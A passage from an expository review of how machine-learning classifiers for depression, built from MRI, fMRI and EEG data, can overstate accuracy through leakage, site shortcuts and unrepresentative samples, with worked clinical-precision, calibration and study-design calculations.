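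A comparable system for depression would follow one patient over months and detect a relapse. It would need recordings from that patient both when well and when depressed, and the test recordings should come from later dates than the training ones. Splitting the recordings at random lets a model train on recordings made after the ones it is tested on. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found that random splitting added an average of 2.3 points to the AUC on datasets that change over time.

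In the studies described here, each participant has one diagnosis for the whole recording, so a model can label every segment correctly just by recognising the person. For a classifier meant to diagnose new people, all of each person's data must therefore be in either the training set or the test set, not both.

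## Scanner, site and recruitment differences that pass for depression

Researchers can keep each person's data on one side of the train-test split, tune only on the training data, and still overestimate how well a classifier recognises depression. If the patients and controls differ in something else, such as the hospital that scanned them, a network can use that difference instead of signs of depression. Patients and controls in the test set differ in the same way, so the network scores well on them too.

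### Recognising the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each scan 100 people. Hospital A runs a depression clinic and scans 80 patients and 20 controls. Hospital B recruits through a population survey and scans 20 patients and 80 controls. The hospitals have different scanners, so all of A's images differ slightly from B's, for example in contrast. Any feature that separates A from B also separates most patients from most controls, so training gives it a large weight. A network that learned only to tell the hospitals apart would call everyone at A depressed and everyone at B healthy, and would be right for 160 of the 200 people.

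Cross-validation with random folds would still give this accuracy of 80 percent, because each fold contains people from both hospitals. At a third hospital, the network would put most people in whichever class their images happened to resemble, so with equal groups it would be right about half the time. Leave-one-site-out testing reveals the shortcut because it tests the network on a hospital that contributed no training data.

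Real datasets can be even more unbalanced. Takahara, Kashiwagi and colleagues, in *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification of psychiatric disorders*, describe a Japanese dataset of 713 people from four centres. Showa University contributed 101 controls and no patients, and Kyoto University contributed 169 controls and 17 patients. A network that labelled everyone from these two centres healthy would misclassify only 17 of 287 people. The Showa controls included 86 men and had an average age of 28, so a network could identify many of them by age and sex alone.

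A study at one hospital with one scanner avoids this shortcut, but it cannot show whether its classifier depends on local circumstances. For example, the patients might come from a ward during the day and the controls in the evening after answering an advertisement, or the hospital might upgrade its scanner between recruiting the two groups. Every fold would contain the same difference, so only testing the classifier on data from elsewhere could reveal the problem. This may be one reason networks classify the Malaysian EEG collection so much more accurately than the six collections that Olbrich and colleagues combined.

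### Age, sex, medication and head movement

Differences in personal characteristics between patients and controls can pass for depression, just as scanner differences can. Sex could do this in the fNIRS data from Wuhan, where a much larger share of patients than controls were female. Brain anatomy changes with age and differs on average between men and women, so a network can partly infer age and sex from a scan. Head movement changes the correlations between regions in fMRI, so if one group moves more, a network may detect movement instead of depression.

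Medication is harder to deal with. Many patients take antidepressants and healthy controls usually do not, so a network could tell the groups apart by detecting the effects of the drug. Leave-one-site-out testing would miss this shortcut, because patients at the new hospital also take antidepressants. The network would be no help, however, with people who have not yet been diagnosed or treated. Researchers can check for the shortcut by testing the network on patients who take no medication.

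### The ENIGMA benchmark

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of the site shortcut in depression. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues later followed up this ENIGMA benchmark with a deep network. The benchmark used structural MRI from 5,365 people (2,288 patients and 3,077 controls) in 30 cohorts worldwide. The 152 measurements from each scan were the thickness and surface area of 68 cortical regions and the volumes of 16 deeper structures.

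The share of patients varied from 23 percent in some cohorts to 100 percent in four cohorts that had no controls. The researchers tested eight conventional classifiers, including support vector machines, logistic regression and a random forest, and tuned them by nested cross-validation. They divided the participants into ten folds in two ways. One put people from every cohort in each fold, with a similar mix of ages and sexes. The other kept each cohort in a single fold, so the classifiers were always tested on cohorts they had not trained on. The researchers ran both versions with and without ComBat, a standard method for removing differences between scanners.

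| Balanced accuracy | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, cohorts mixed across folds | 60.9–63.9% | 50.7–52.9% |
| All patients, whole cohorts held out | 50.2–52.7% | 50.6–52.0% |
| Patients on antidepressants, cohorts mixed | 71.6% | 53.4% |
| Patients on antidepressants, whole cohorts held out | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| Patients not on antidepressants, cohorts mixed | 56.4% | 52.9% |
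| Patients not on antidepressants, whole cohorts held out | 56.4% | 52.8% |

The first two rows give the range over the eight classifiers. Their accuracy was at most 64 percent when the cohorts were mixed, and close to chance when whole cohorts were held out or ComBat had removed the scanner differences.

A rule based only on each person's cohort, not their scan, would have scored higher than all eight. The rule would label everyone depressed in cohorts where the share of patients was above the overall 42.6 percent, and everyone else healthy. With the published group sizes, it would correctly label 1,512 of the 2,288 patients and 2,092 of the 3,077 controls, a balanced accuracy of 67 percent.

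Belov and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify each person's cohort from the same brain measurements, and it was far more accurate than the depression classifiers. It was most accurate when predicting the type of scanner, and removing the effects of age and sex made little difference. In a second check, they equalised the numbers of patients and controls within every cohort and dropped the four cohorts without controls. With cohorts mixed across the folds, balanced accuracy fell from 61 to 53 percent, so most of the accuracy above chance had come from differences between cohorts in the proportion of patients.

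In the antidepressant subgroup, accuracy was 71.6 percent in the mixed test but only 56.0 percent in new cohorts. The likelier explanation for the higher figure is that the medicated patients came mainly from certain cohorts, which would make it easier to guess the diagnosis from the scanner. More severe illness among medicated patients or a visible trace of the drugs in the brain could also raise accuracy, but either effect should largely survive in new cohorts.

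### What ComBat does

ComBat originated in genetics, where laboratories needed to combine measurements made in different batches. It treats each brain measurement as a sum of several parts:

value = a + Xβ + γ + δε

Here a is the overall average, X holds characteristics whose effects the researchers want to keep, such as age and sex, and β is the size of those effects. The centre's scanner shifts every value by γ and stretches the remaining variation ε by a factor δ. ComBat estimates γ and δ for each centre and removes them:

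harmonised value = (value − a − Xβ − γ) / δ + a + Xβ

Estimates from a centre with only 40 people are unreliable, so ComBat pulls them towards the pattern it finds across all the measurements.

ComBat cannot distinguish the effect of a centre's scanner on its average from the effect of its patients. If depression thins a brain region and a centre scanned only patients, ComBat will remove the thinning as a scanner effect. Belov and colleagues, who had expected ComBat to improve every classifier, concede that it may have removed weak but real differences in this way.

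Their own data suggest that this was not the main reason for the low accuracy. The results for held-out cohorts and for equalised groups were just as poor without ComBat. Classifiers trained and tested within one of the larger cohorts, where there are no cohort differences to remove, reached only 50 to 55 percent. Based on the group sizes, differences between cohorts account for about 15 percent of the variation in diagnosis, so subtracting each cohort's average would shrink a true difference between patients and controls by about 15 percent. If the brain measurements supported an accuracy of 64 percent, that loss would lower it to about 62 percent, not 52.

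Takahara and colleagues also scanned the same nine volunteers at each of four centres. Differences between scans of the same volunteer cannot come from recruitment, so they could estimate the effect of each centre's equipment separately from recruitment differences and subtract it. This correction works only for centres that the volunteers visited.

### How harmonisation can leak

Fitting ComBat to the whole sample lets the test participants influence the correction. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that this kind of leak had little or no effect, but it can matter more if researchers include the diagnosis in X to keep ComBat from removing its effect. The formula then adds (1 − 1/δ) times the estimated effect of depression to each patient's harmonised value. At a centre where δ is 2, every patient, including those in the test group, receives half of that effect because of their diagnosis. Takahara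 and colleagues left the diagnosis out of X for this reason.

*Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction* (Ju, Collas and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in predicting age from brain connections. The harmonisation was set to preserve age, among other characteristics, so in the pooled tests it used the true ages of the people in the test set. The researchers warn that these results do not show how well a model would predict an unknown age. When they held out a whole dataset, they harmonised only the training data.

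ComBat also needs data from a centre to estimate that centre's γ and δ, so it cannot correct scans from a new hospital until the hospital has scanned a group of local people. If most of them were patients, the correction could remove some of the differences associated with depression.

### Classifiers that keep some accuracy at new centres

Resting-state fMRI has done better than anatomical scans in this kind of test. The table lists recent results from centres or datasets held out of training.

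| | Training data | Test data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 16 Chinese centres | Each of 17 centres in turn | 73% (63–88%) | 0.72 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 17 Chinese centres | Four Japanese centres | 66–74% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | 683 people in Japan | 525 other people in Japan | 66–68% | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 21 Chinese centres | Four centres in turn | 63.6% (58–66%) | 0.69 |
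| Wang and colleagues | 22 Chinese centres | Each of 25 centres in turn | 64.4% | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight Japanese scanning environments | Each of 11 in turn | 78.8% | 0.84 |

The highest Chinese figure comes from Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*. Their graph network learns which brain connections matter for the diagnosis and discards the others. Without harmonisation, its accuracy at the 17 held-out centres ranged from 54 to 85 percent and averaged 67 percent. With ComBat, it ranged from 63 to 88 percent and averaged 73 percent. Accuracy rose at 13 centres and fell at two. ComBat lowered the mixed-cohort scores in the ENIGMA benchmark because it removed scanner differences that had served as a shortcut. That shortcut is useless at a new centre, so removing it from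 the training data can help a network to learn something else.

Zheng and colleagues state that they did not use the held-out centre for tuning or for fitting ComBat. They say they applied the fitted ComBat to that centre, but they do not explain which values of γ and δ they used. Their 17 centres seem to include the duplicate records, which may have raised the accuracy at one or two centres.

Education is another possible shortcut in these data. The patients had 12.0 years of schooling on average and the controls 13.6, with a standard deviation of 3.4 years. A rule based on education alone would classify about 59 percent of people correctly if the years were normally distributed. Zheng and colleagues used ComBat to preserve the effect of education on the scans. Removing the effects of age, sex and head movement lowered the network's accuracy by only about two percentage points in ten-fold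 cross-validation, but they did not include education in this check.

The results in Japan are weaker than they look. The abstract reports a sensitivity of 0.78, which should mean that the network identified 78 percent of the patients. Takahara and colleagues list almost the same numbers of patients and controls at these four centres, and the published scores fit those numbers only if the "positive" class is the healthy controls. At one centre, the scores match 42 of 49 controls and 6 of 16 patients classified correctly, an accuracy of 74 percent, which is slightly lower than labelling everyone healthy would give. Across the four centres, the network seems to have classified about 78 percent of the controls but only 56 percent of the patients correctly, a balanced accuracy of about 67 percent.

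Yamashita, Itahashi and Sakai (2026) reached similar accuracy with a simpler linear method. They trained it on 138 patients and 545 controls, using up to 71,631 brain connections per person, and tested it on a separate dataset of 185 patients and 340 controls. With all the connections, the classifier correctly identified 73.5 percent of the patients and 62.9 percent of the controls, a balanced accuracy of 68 percent. Preselecting connections in five different ways, using only the training data, changed the accuracy by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

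Yamashita and colleagues also looked for the main patterns of variation in the training scans. One pattern was related to depression, 12 to the imaging site, seven to age and five to sex. The depression pattern was unrelated to the other factors in the training data, but was related to age in the second dataset. The connections that contributed most to it differed more between patients and controls than those chosen by other methods. However, scans of volunteers who travelled between centres showed that these connections also varied more than twice as much between scanners as the average connection. This may be why using them alone did not improve the predictions.

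Takahara and colleagues compared 360 ways of building a depression classifier, combining different brain maps, connection measures, harmonisation methods and algorithms. They trained each version on data from four centres, tested it on 449 people from four others, then swapped the two datasets. The swap guards against choosing a method that suits only one training set. But if they ranked the methods by their scores on both datasets, the top method's score is still likely to be too high.

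### Training a network to ignore the centre

Some networks are trained with domain generalisation, which uses data from several centres and favours patterns common to all of them. Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *M2LG-DG*, trained a network to give similar internal representations to people with the same diagnosis, but only when they came from different centres. Scans of two patients from the same centre may look alike because they were made on the same scanner, so the training does not reward the network for matching them.

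The researchers chose four test centres by size alone, before any training, and kept each one out of every step, including preprocessing and tuning. They also removed duplicate records. The network, which combined scans with age, sex and education, averaged 63.6 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.69. The AUC was 0.62 with scans alone and 0.57 with personal data alone, so the personal data contributed to the combined result.

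Hasan and colleagues found that the type of error varied widely between centres. The network correctly identified 46 percent of patients and 85 percent of controls at one centre, but 75 percent of patients and 38 percent of controls at another. They attribute the variation to differences in scanning and in the mix of participants. A scanner difference that shifts everyone's scores in the same direction would raise one of these rates and lower the other.

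Wang and colleagues recalculated each person's brain connections from random blocks of the same scan and gave more weight to patterns that stayed stable. In each round they used one centre for testing, two for tuning and the rest for training. Their Chinese sample is the full collection of 2,428 people, so it still includes the duplicated centre, but the duplication can affect only two of the 25 results.

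They also tested all their networks with ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which shows how accuracy changed when the networks were tested on a new centre. In the Japanese data, a basic graph network fell from 75.3 to 61.7 percent and another standard network from 71.2 to 51.9 percent, while their own fell only from 80.8 to 78.8 percent. In the Chinese data, the basic network lost less than one point and their own gained two. All the Chinese centres had both patients and controls, but some Japanese centres had hardly any patients, so a network could probably gain more accuracy from recognising the centre in the Japanese data.

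The 78.8 percent accuracy is about ten points higher than the other Japanese results. Wang and colleagues count 11 "acquisition environments" instead of hospitals, and if two of them belong to the same hospital, the network may have trained on recordings very similar to those it was tested on. Excluding that figure, the fMRI classifiers are right about 64 to 73 percent of the time at new centres, well below the figures from small studies but above the 51 percent or so for classifiers that use brain anatomy.

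### Why a narrow sample can be easier to classify

A small study can reach high accuracy without error or shortcut learning. Schnack and Kahn (2016) found that maximum accuracy in schizophrenia studies fell as samples grew, and argue that small studies often recruit people who are very alike. A single clinic may accept only patients of a certain age with no other illness, and compare them with controls chosen just as narrowly. This leaves less unrelated variation to hide the difference between the groups.

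Suppose a brain measurement differs by an average of D between patients and controls and varies with a standard deviation of σ within each group. A broader sample adds further variation with a standard deviation of τ, from age, other illnesses, medication and scanners. If everything is normally distributed, the best balanced accuracy from this measurement is

Φ(D / (2√(σ² + τ²)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If D is twice σ, the accuracy in a narrow sample with no added variation is 84 percent. If τ is also twice σ, it falls to 67 percent, although depression has exactly the same effect on the brain. The 84 percent is correct for people who would have met the narrow study's entry criteria, and too high for everyone else.

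This effect may explain part of the gap between the Chinese results. Zheng and colleagues used about 1,600 people who passed strict quality rules, while Wang and colleagues used all 2,428. Both tested three standard graph networks with ten-fold cross-validation and the same brain atlas. The networks scored 61, 65 and 65 percent on the selected sample, and 57, 59 and 56 percent on the full sample. Differences in tuning could also contribute, but the selected people seem easier to classify.

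Studying narrower groups has not improved accuracy for structural scans. Belov and colleagues separately analysed men, women, first episodes, repeated episodes, and illness that began in adolescence or adulthood. Accuracy in held-out cohorts did not exceed 55 percent for any of these groups, with or without ComBat. Each group still combined people from many countries and scanners, so accuracy could be higher at a single clinic that selects its patients carefully.

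Researchers can test whether a classifier's high accuracy came from luck or from narrow recruitment by recruiting a second group at the same clinic with the same entry criteria. Accuracy due to luck should fall in the second group, while accuracy due to narrow recruitment should hold there and fall only when the classifier is tested on a broader range of people. A classifier that uses a shortcut specific to the clinic's scanner or recruitment would also stay accurate in the second group, so researchers would need to test it on similarly selected people from another hospital as well.

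## What a reported accuracy would mean in a clinic

Even if a classifier had 85 percent recall and 85 percent specificity for new people at any hospital, its value to a doctor would depend on how common depression is among the people tested, what other conditions they might have, and whether a cheaper test works as well.

### Precision when one person in ten is depressed

The same classifier gives very different results in a study with equal groups and in a clinic where one person in ten has depression. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 people in each setting.

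| | Half are depressed | One in ten is depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found | 425 | 85 |
| Depressed people missed | 75 | 15 |
| Other people labelled depressed | 75 | 135 |
| Other people cleared | 425 | 765 |
| Precision | 85.0% | 38.6% |
| Share of cleared people who are not depressed | 85.0% | 98.1% |

In the clinic, most people the classifier labels as depressed do not have depression. To raise precision to 50 percent without losing recall, it would need a specificity of about 91 percent.

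A depression rate of one in ten is realistic for screening. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* combined 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a nine-question form, in which 4,541 of 44,503 participants (10 percent) had major depression. The studies were not limited to primary care, and individual clinics can differ widely. The percentages in *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*, a study of primary care patients in Botswana, match 105 depressed people out of 257, or 41 percent. At that rate, the classifier's precision would be 80 percent.

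The fMRI classifier by Yamashita and colleagues, which had a recall of 73.5 percent and a specificity of 62.9 percent, is a more realistic example of what a scan can do. If one in ten people tested were depressed, a positive result would raise a person's probability of depression only from 10 to 18 percent.

Even a very accurate test can give many false positives when few of the people tested have depression. *Validation of screening tools for common mental health disorders* tested the PHQ-9 on people receiving methadone treatment in Hanoi, 10.5 percent of whom had major depression. Recall was 95.2 percent and specificity 91.9 percent, but precision was only 58 percent. These figures are consistent with 69 positive results, of which 40 were correct.

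### Healthy volunteers and the people doctors see

Telling depression from bipolar disorder, anxiety, grief or a physical illness such as an underactive thyroid is harder than telling a depressed person from a healthy volunteer, which a doctor rarely has to do. Bipolar disorder is especially easy to confuse with depression because depressive episodes can have the same symptoms in both. Only a past period of mania or hypomania (abnormally high mood and energy) separates them, and the treatments differ.

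Few studies test classifiers on the kinds of patients a clinician would need to diagnose. Of the 201 diagnostic studies that Sowerby and colleagues found, 193 included healthy controls and 32 included people with bipolar disorder (16 percent, though the review says a fifth). Including people with bipolar disorder doesn't mean that the researchers tried to distinguish it from depression. Only 54 studies focused on people who were not taking medication and 22 included people in their first episode, although people being newly diagnosed are usually untreated.

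There is some evidence that classifiers respond to mental illness in general. Morgado describes models trained on eating disorders that also recognised alcohol use disorder and MDD, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93, and sees this as a sign that the illnesses share underlying risks. If so, a classifier that detects what they share could separate patients from healthy people but still be poor at telling one illness from another.

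Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people at a clinic have depression, 300 have another condition that resembles it, and 600 have neither. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly labels as depressed 15 percent of the people with neither, as it did with the study's volunteers, and half of those with the similar condition. That produces 90 and 150 false alarms. Compared with a 15 percent error rate for everyone without depression, the same classifier's precision falls from 39 to 26 percent and its specificity from 85 to 73 percent.

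### The same accuracy from nine questions

*Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 questionnaire had a recall of 85 percent (95 percent confidence interval 79 to 89) and a specificity of 85 percent (82 to 87), measured against semi-structured interviews. The questionnaire takes a few minutes to complete and does not require a scanner.

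The PHQ-9 does worse in some places. Among the patients in Botswana, a score of 10 or more had a recall of 68.6 percent and a specificity of 79.6 percent. Its results are also unstable in small samples. Half of the 100 studies had 28 or fewer depressed participants, and the best cut-off in individual studies ranged from 3 to 18. The PHQ-9 also has a built-in advantage, because the interview used to check it covers the same symptoms.

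A scan could still be useful if it added information to the questionnaire. In a clinic where one person in ten is depressed, the odds of depression before any test are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies the odds by recall / (1 − specificity), and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − recall) / specificity. A positive PHQ-9 result multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, which raises them to 0.63, a probability of 39 percent.

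If the person then had a scan and the fMRI classifier labelled them depressed, the probability of depression would rise to about 56 percent. If it labelled them healthy, the probability would fall to about 21 percent. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, which favours the scan. The doctor would have to interview the person after either result.

### Calibration

A classifier that gives a probability is more useful than one that gives only a label, as long as the probabilities are well calibrated. For example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30 percent probability should have depression.

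Training on equal groups makes the probabilities too high for a clinic. If π₀ is the share of patients in the training data and π is the share in the clinic, the correction is:

corrected odds = original odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

With π₀ at 50 percent and π at 10 percent, the correction divides the odds by nine. A network output of 80 percent then becomes 31 percent, and an output of 50 percent becomes 10 percent. The correction assumes that the network was calibrated for the study's participants and that people with and without depression at the clinic resemble those in the study, so researchers have to check calibration on people from the clinic.

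Researchers usually check whether predicted probabilities are accurate by grouping people with similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who are depressed. A small study cannot do this well. If 50 people are divided into five groups of ten, an observed depression rate of 30 percent in one group has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

According to Morgado, a review of neuroimaging models for psychiatric diagnosis found that researchers had rarely validated the models externally and had never assessed their calibration. It rated 83.1 percent of the models as having a high risk of bias and 71.7 percent as having too small a sample, and judged none applicable to clinical practice.

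Research on diagnosing depression from speech has similar gaps. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, reviewed 37 evaluations, after excluding studies with fewer than 50 people and those that split recordings by segment. Only 32 percent tested a model on an independent dataset, and 8 percent took place in a working clinic or community setting. None applied a finished model to new patients before their diagnosis was known.

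### Net benefit

Calibrated probabilities matter because doctors act on them. Net benefit measures whether acting on a test does more good than treating everyone the same way. The doctor first chooses a threshold t, the probability of depression at which a full diagnostic interview becomes worthwhile. A threshold of 10 percent means accepting up to nine unnecessary interviews for each depressed person found, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a patient. For n people:

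net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The table gives the result per 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. A value of 70 is as good as finding 70 of the depressed people with no false alarms. Interviewing nobody always gives a value of zero.

| Threshold | Interview everyone | PHQ-9 | fMRI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 78 | 56 |
| 10% | 0 | 70 | 36 |
| 20% | −125 | 51 | −10 |
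| 50% | −800 | −50 | −260 |

At a threshold of 10 percent, the fMRI classifier is better than interviewing everyone or nobody, but the questionnaire is about twice as good. At 20 percent, the classifier is worse than no test. At 50 percent, a threshold that might apply if a doctor prescribed medication based on the result alone, both tests would do more harm than good.

Decision-curve analysis plots these values over a range of thresholds. The table keeps each test's cut-off fixed, but a model with calibrated probabilities could raise its cut-off along with the threshold, which would reduce the losses in the lower rows. Net benefit leaves out the cost of the test, which is much higher for a scan than for a form.

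### The interview diagnosis as the standard

All these calculations assume that the interview diagnosis is correct. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) measured how well two clinicians agree on that diagnosis. At 11 academic centres, clinicians separately interviewed the same patients on different occasions, using their usual methods. On the scale introduced earlier, known as kappa, their agreement on major depressive disorder was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes as "questionable". Agreement was much better for some other conditions. *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, reports a kappa of 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

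If two clinicians each diagnose a share p of patients, the chance that the second confirms a diagnosis made by the first is p + κ(1 − p). With p at 30 percent and a kappa (κ) of 0.28, this is about 50 percent.

The trials may understate what careful diagnosis can achieve. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, notes that the clinicians had to decide after a single interview with little information from other sources. Structured interviews, which use fixed questions, give more consistent diagnoses. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a kappa of 0.69 for depressive disorders, which would raise the 50 percent above to 78 percent. Many classifier studies use such interviews, including 111 of the 201 collected by Sowerby and colleagues that used the best-known one, the SCID.

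A classifier trained on interview diagnoses is also trained on the interviewers' mistakes. The correction that Winter and colleagues applied estimates how much these mistakes lower the measured accuracy, but it cannot identify which diagnoses are wrong. A classifier that detected depression perfectly would be marked wrong wherever the interviewer was mistaken, so one that copied the mistakes would score higher. Agreement with interviews therefore cannot show that a classifier is better than an interview. That would take evidence from outside the interview, such as how the illness develops over the following months.

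### What regulators have cleared

Japan's health ministry approved an fMRI program called XNef-Brainalyzer on 5 March 2025. Its developers, ATR, XNef and Hiroshima University, describe it in the press release *AIを活用した精神疾患の診断を補助する医療機器の薬事承認取得* (2025). A resting scan of about ten minutes gives the correlations between 379 brain regions, and a trained model turns these 71,631 correlations into a single number. The classifier by Yamashita and colleagues has the same number of region pairs.

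The approval is the first of two stages and covers less than a diagnosis of depression. XNef's vice-president, Yuki Sakai (酒井), explains the process in *うつ病の客観的診断を目指した疾病診断用プログラム医療機器の二段階承認*, slides for a symposium held by the Japanese regulator, PMDA. In the first stage, a company can submit laboratory tests of how well a device measures something, without a new clinical trial, but may claim only what those tests support. XNef may therefore describe the result only as a "brain-circuit index". It hopes to change this to "depression probability" in the second stage, for which it planned to apply in fiscal 2026 (ending March 2027). PMDA expects second-stage applications to need data from everyday clinical use.

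*Objective depression diagnosis based on brain networks* (2025), a news article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reports an accuracy of 70 percent on 285 healthy people and 236 patients from five hospitals. The 95 percent confidence interval for a sample of this size is 66 to 74 percent. If recall and specificity were both 70 percent, then in a clinic where one person in ten is depressed, only about 21 percent of the people classified as depressed would have depression.

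Sakai also describes the marker as at least twice as stable as doctors' diagnoses. A valid measurement must be stable, but stability alone does not make it valid. A program that measured skull size would give almost the same answer every time but reveal nothing about depression. Clinical trials for the second stage are under way. According to its registration, jRCT's *Clinical study of patients with major depressive disorder and healthy participants* (2022), one of them also compares patients with healthy people.

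Taiwan seems to have cleared an EEG system for diagnosing depression. A trade-fair listing, BIO Asia-Taiwan's *Stress EEG Assessment System*, describes software that calculates a probability of depression from 90 seconds of brain activity. The exhibitor states that Taiwan's regulator has cleared it for this use and that more than 400 cases support it, but a seller's description is weaker evidence than a regulator's decision. The listing also recommends the system for screening in companies and communities, where precision would be much lower than in a study with equal numbers of patients and controls. South Korea cleared an AI program for depression in December 2024, but BioWorld reports that it uses medical records, not a physiological recording.

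Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, described the number of authorised diagnostic devices for mental health in the United States as limited. The article's examples, which were not a complete list, were for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism, and none was for depression. For a diagnostic aid, the FDA considers how the device would fit into existing assessments and what the current alternatives are. For depression, those alternatives include the PHQ-9.

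The company Kintsugi tried to get FDA authorisation for a program that looks for depression in 20 seconds of speech. It compared the program with structured interviews in a prospective, double-blind study, a stronger design than most of the brain-imaging studies described here used. Kintsugi has since announced that it is closing its commercial operations.

In July 2026, the FDA cleared Universal Brain's EEG cap for measuring brain function, according to Medical Design & Development's *FDA Approves Brain Function-Measuring Baseball Cap*. The company is only now starting studies of whether the measurements predict how patients respond to antidepressants.

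### Predicting the response to treatment

Predicting treatment response may be a better use for these recordings. Everyone tested already has the diagnosis, so researchers don't need healthy volunteers. The label is whether symptoms improve, which they can observe some weeks later. Doctors also have few other ways to choose a treatment, and often try one after another. Sowerby and colleagues found 119 studies of treatment response in depression, compared with 201 on diagnosis.

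The prediction still has to be specific to a treatment. A diagram in Hiroshima University's *人工知能技術と脳科学の精神疾患診断治療への応用* divides patients into three groups by their brain connections, with remission rates of about 60, 30 and 15 percent. If the first group recovered more often on every treatment, knowing a patient's group would help predict recovery but not choose a drug. Sakai reports signs that such groups respond differently to SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, but acknowledges that their clinical significance is not yet established. An earlier set of brain-based subgroups was not replicated in other data.

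High accuracy in predicting treatment response needs the same scrutiny as high accuracy in diagnosis. The apparent advantage of MRI over clinical information, for example, may come partly from leakage. Precision also depends on how common remission is. According to JST's article, about 20 percent of patients reach remission within eight weeks. At that rate, a predictor of remission with 85 percent recall and specificity would have a precision of 59 percent.

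A randomised trial can test directly whether the predictions help patients. Universal Brain and four Japanese clinical centres are running one, according to *脳機能指標に基づいたうつ病治療反応性予測AIの開発* (2026), a summary from Japan's medical research agency, AMED. They record EEG responses at the start and after 2, 4, 8 and 24 weeks, and compare treatment results between an intervention group and a control group. The symptom raters do not know which group each patient is in. They aim to raise the remission rate at 24 weeks by 15 percentage points and shorten the time to remission by 30 percent. If 30 percent of the control group reached remission, a trial would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point gain.

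## An evaluation that would make the claim trustworthy

Researchers can prevent most of the errors described so far by making a few decisions in the right order. The analysis mainly takes computing time, but recruiting enough people at enough hospitals is expensive.

### Start with the clinical question

The first step is to state which people the classifier is for, which decision it should inform and what doctors would do without it. For example, researchers might ask whether a resting fMRI scan can identify which primary care patients with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more have depression according to a structured interview. Stating the question prevents them from testing on clear-cut patients and very healthy volunteers and then claiming the same accuracy for a clinic. It also makes the task harder, because they must recruit people with anxiety, bipolar disorder or grief as well.

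Current practice is the standard a classifier has to beat. Jentsch, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*, cite a meta-analysis in which general practitioners recognised 50.1 percent of patients with depression and had a specificity of 81.3 percent. At those rates, if one patient in ten has depression, only 23 percent of the patients the doctors identify as depressed would have it. A classifier could beat that without being very accurate, but it would also have to beat the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

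### How many people the test needs

Researchers have to calculate the size of each group separately, because recall depends only on the patients and specificity only on the controls. For an expected recall of 85 percent and a margin of 5 points, the earlier sample-size formula gives 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 196 patients. The last column below shows how many people researchers must recruit to find that many patients when one person in ten is depressed.

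| Expected recall and specificity | Patients | Controls | People to recruit at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 85% | 196 | 196 | 1,960 |
| 73.5% and 62.9% (the fMRI classifier by Yamashita and colleagues) | 300 | 359 | 3,000 |
| Unknown (50% is the worst case) | 385 | 385 | 3,850 |

Researchers who recruit by diagnosis need only 392 people for the first row, but their sample will not resemble a clinic population. In a clinic sample of 1,960, the 1,764 people without depression would give specificity a margin of error of only 1.7 points, so the required sample size depends on the number of patients with depression. That number varies by chance, and about half of samples this size would include fewer than the 196 needed. To have a 95 percent chance of including enough, researchers need about 2,200 people, or 2,450 if one scan in ten is unusable.

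Testing the scan only in people with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more can make the study much cheaper. Based on the questionnaire's accuracy from the previous section, about 39 percent of those people would have depression. Researchers would give the questionnaire to about 2,300 people but scan only about 510.

These numbers hold only if the classifier works equally well at every centre, but in the test by Hasan and colleagues recall was 46 percent at one centre and 75 percent at another. If recall varies between centres with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin around the average recall from ten centres cannot fall below 6.2 points, however many patients each centre recruits. A margin of 5 points would require at least 16 centres.

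### Splitting, tuning and the final test

The next step is to split the data by person and by centre. All of a person's data, including repeat visits and duplicate records, must be on the same side of the split, and so must all of a centre's data. This stops the network from scoring well by recognising individuals or scanners. It also makes the training set smaller and less varied, and usually lowers the score.

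Holding out whole centres for testing also requires each centre to have both patients and controls. Jentsch and colleagues tested a panel of blood and urine measurements on 160 patients and 120 controls from three cohorts. One cohort had no controls, so they used the same controls for training and testing in every round. The AUC was 0.81 in ordinary cross-validation and between 0.62 and 0.72 when they held out each cohort's patients in turn. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the model had trained on the same controls it was tested on.

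Researchers should then make every choice that depends on the data using only the training data, usually by nested cross-validation. These choices include selecting features, correcting for scanner differences, deciding when to stop training and setting the cut-off. This removes the bias from picking the best of many versions and mainly requires more computing time. Jentsch and colleagues selected their measurements using all 280 people before cross-validating, so their 0.81 is probably too high as well.

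Before the final test, researchers should deposit the finished network, the preparation code and the cut-off in a dated public archive. They should then run the network once on the locked test set. This protects the score from unrecorded choices, although setting aside test data leaves less for training. They must publish the result even if it is disappointing.

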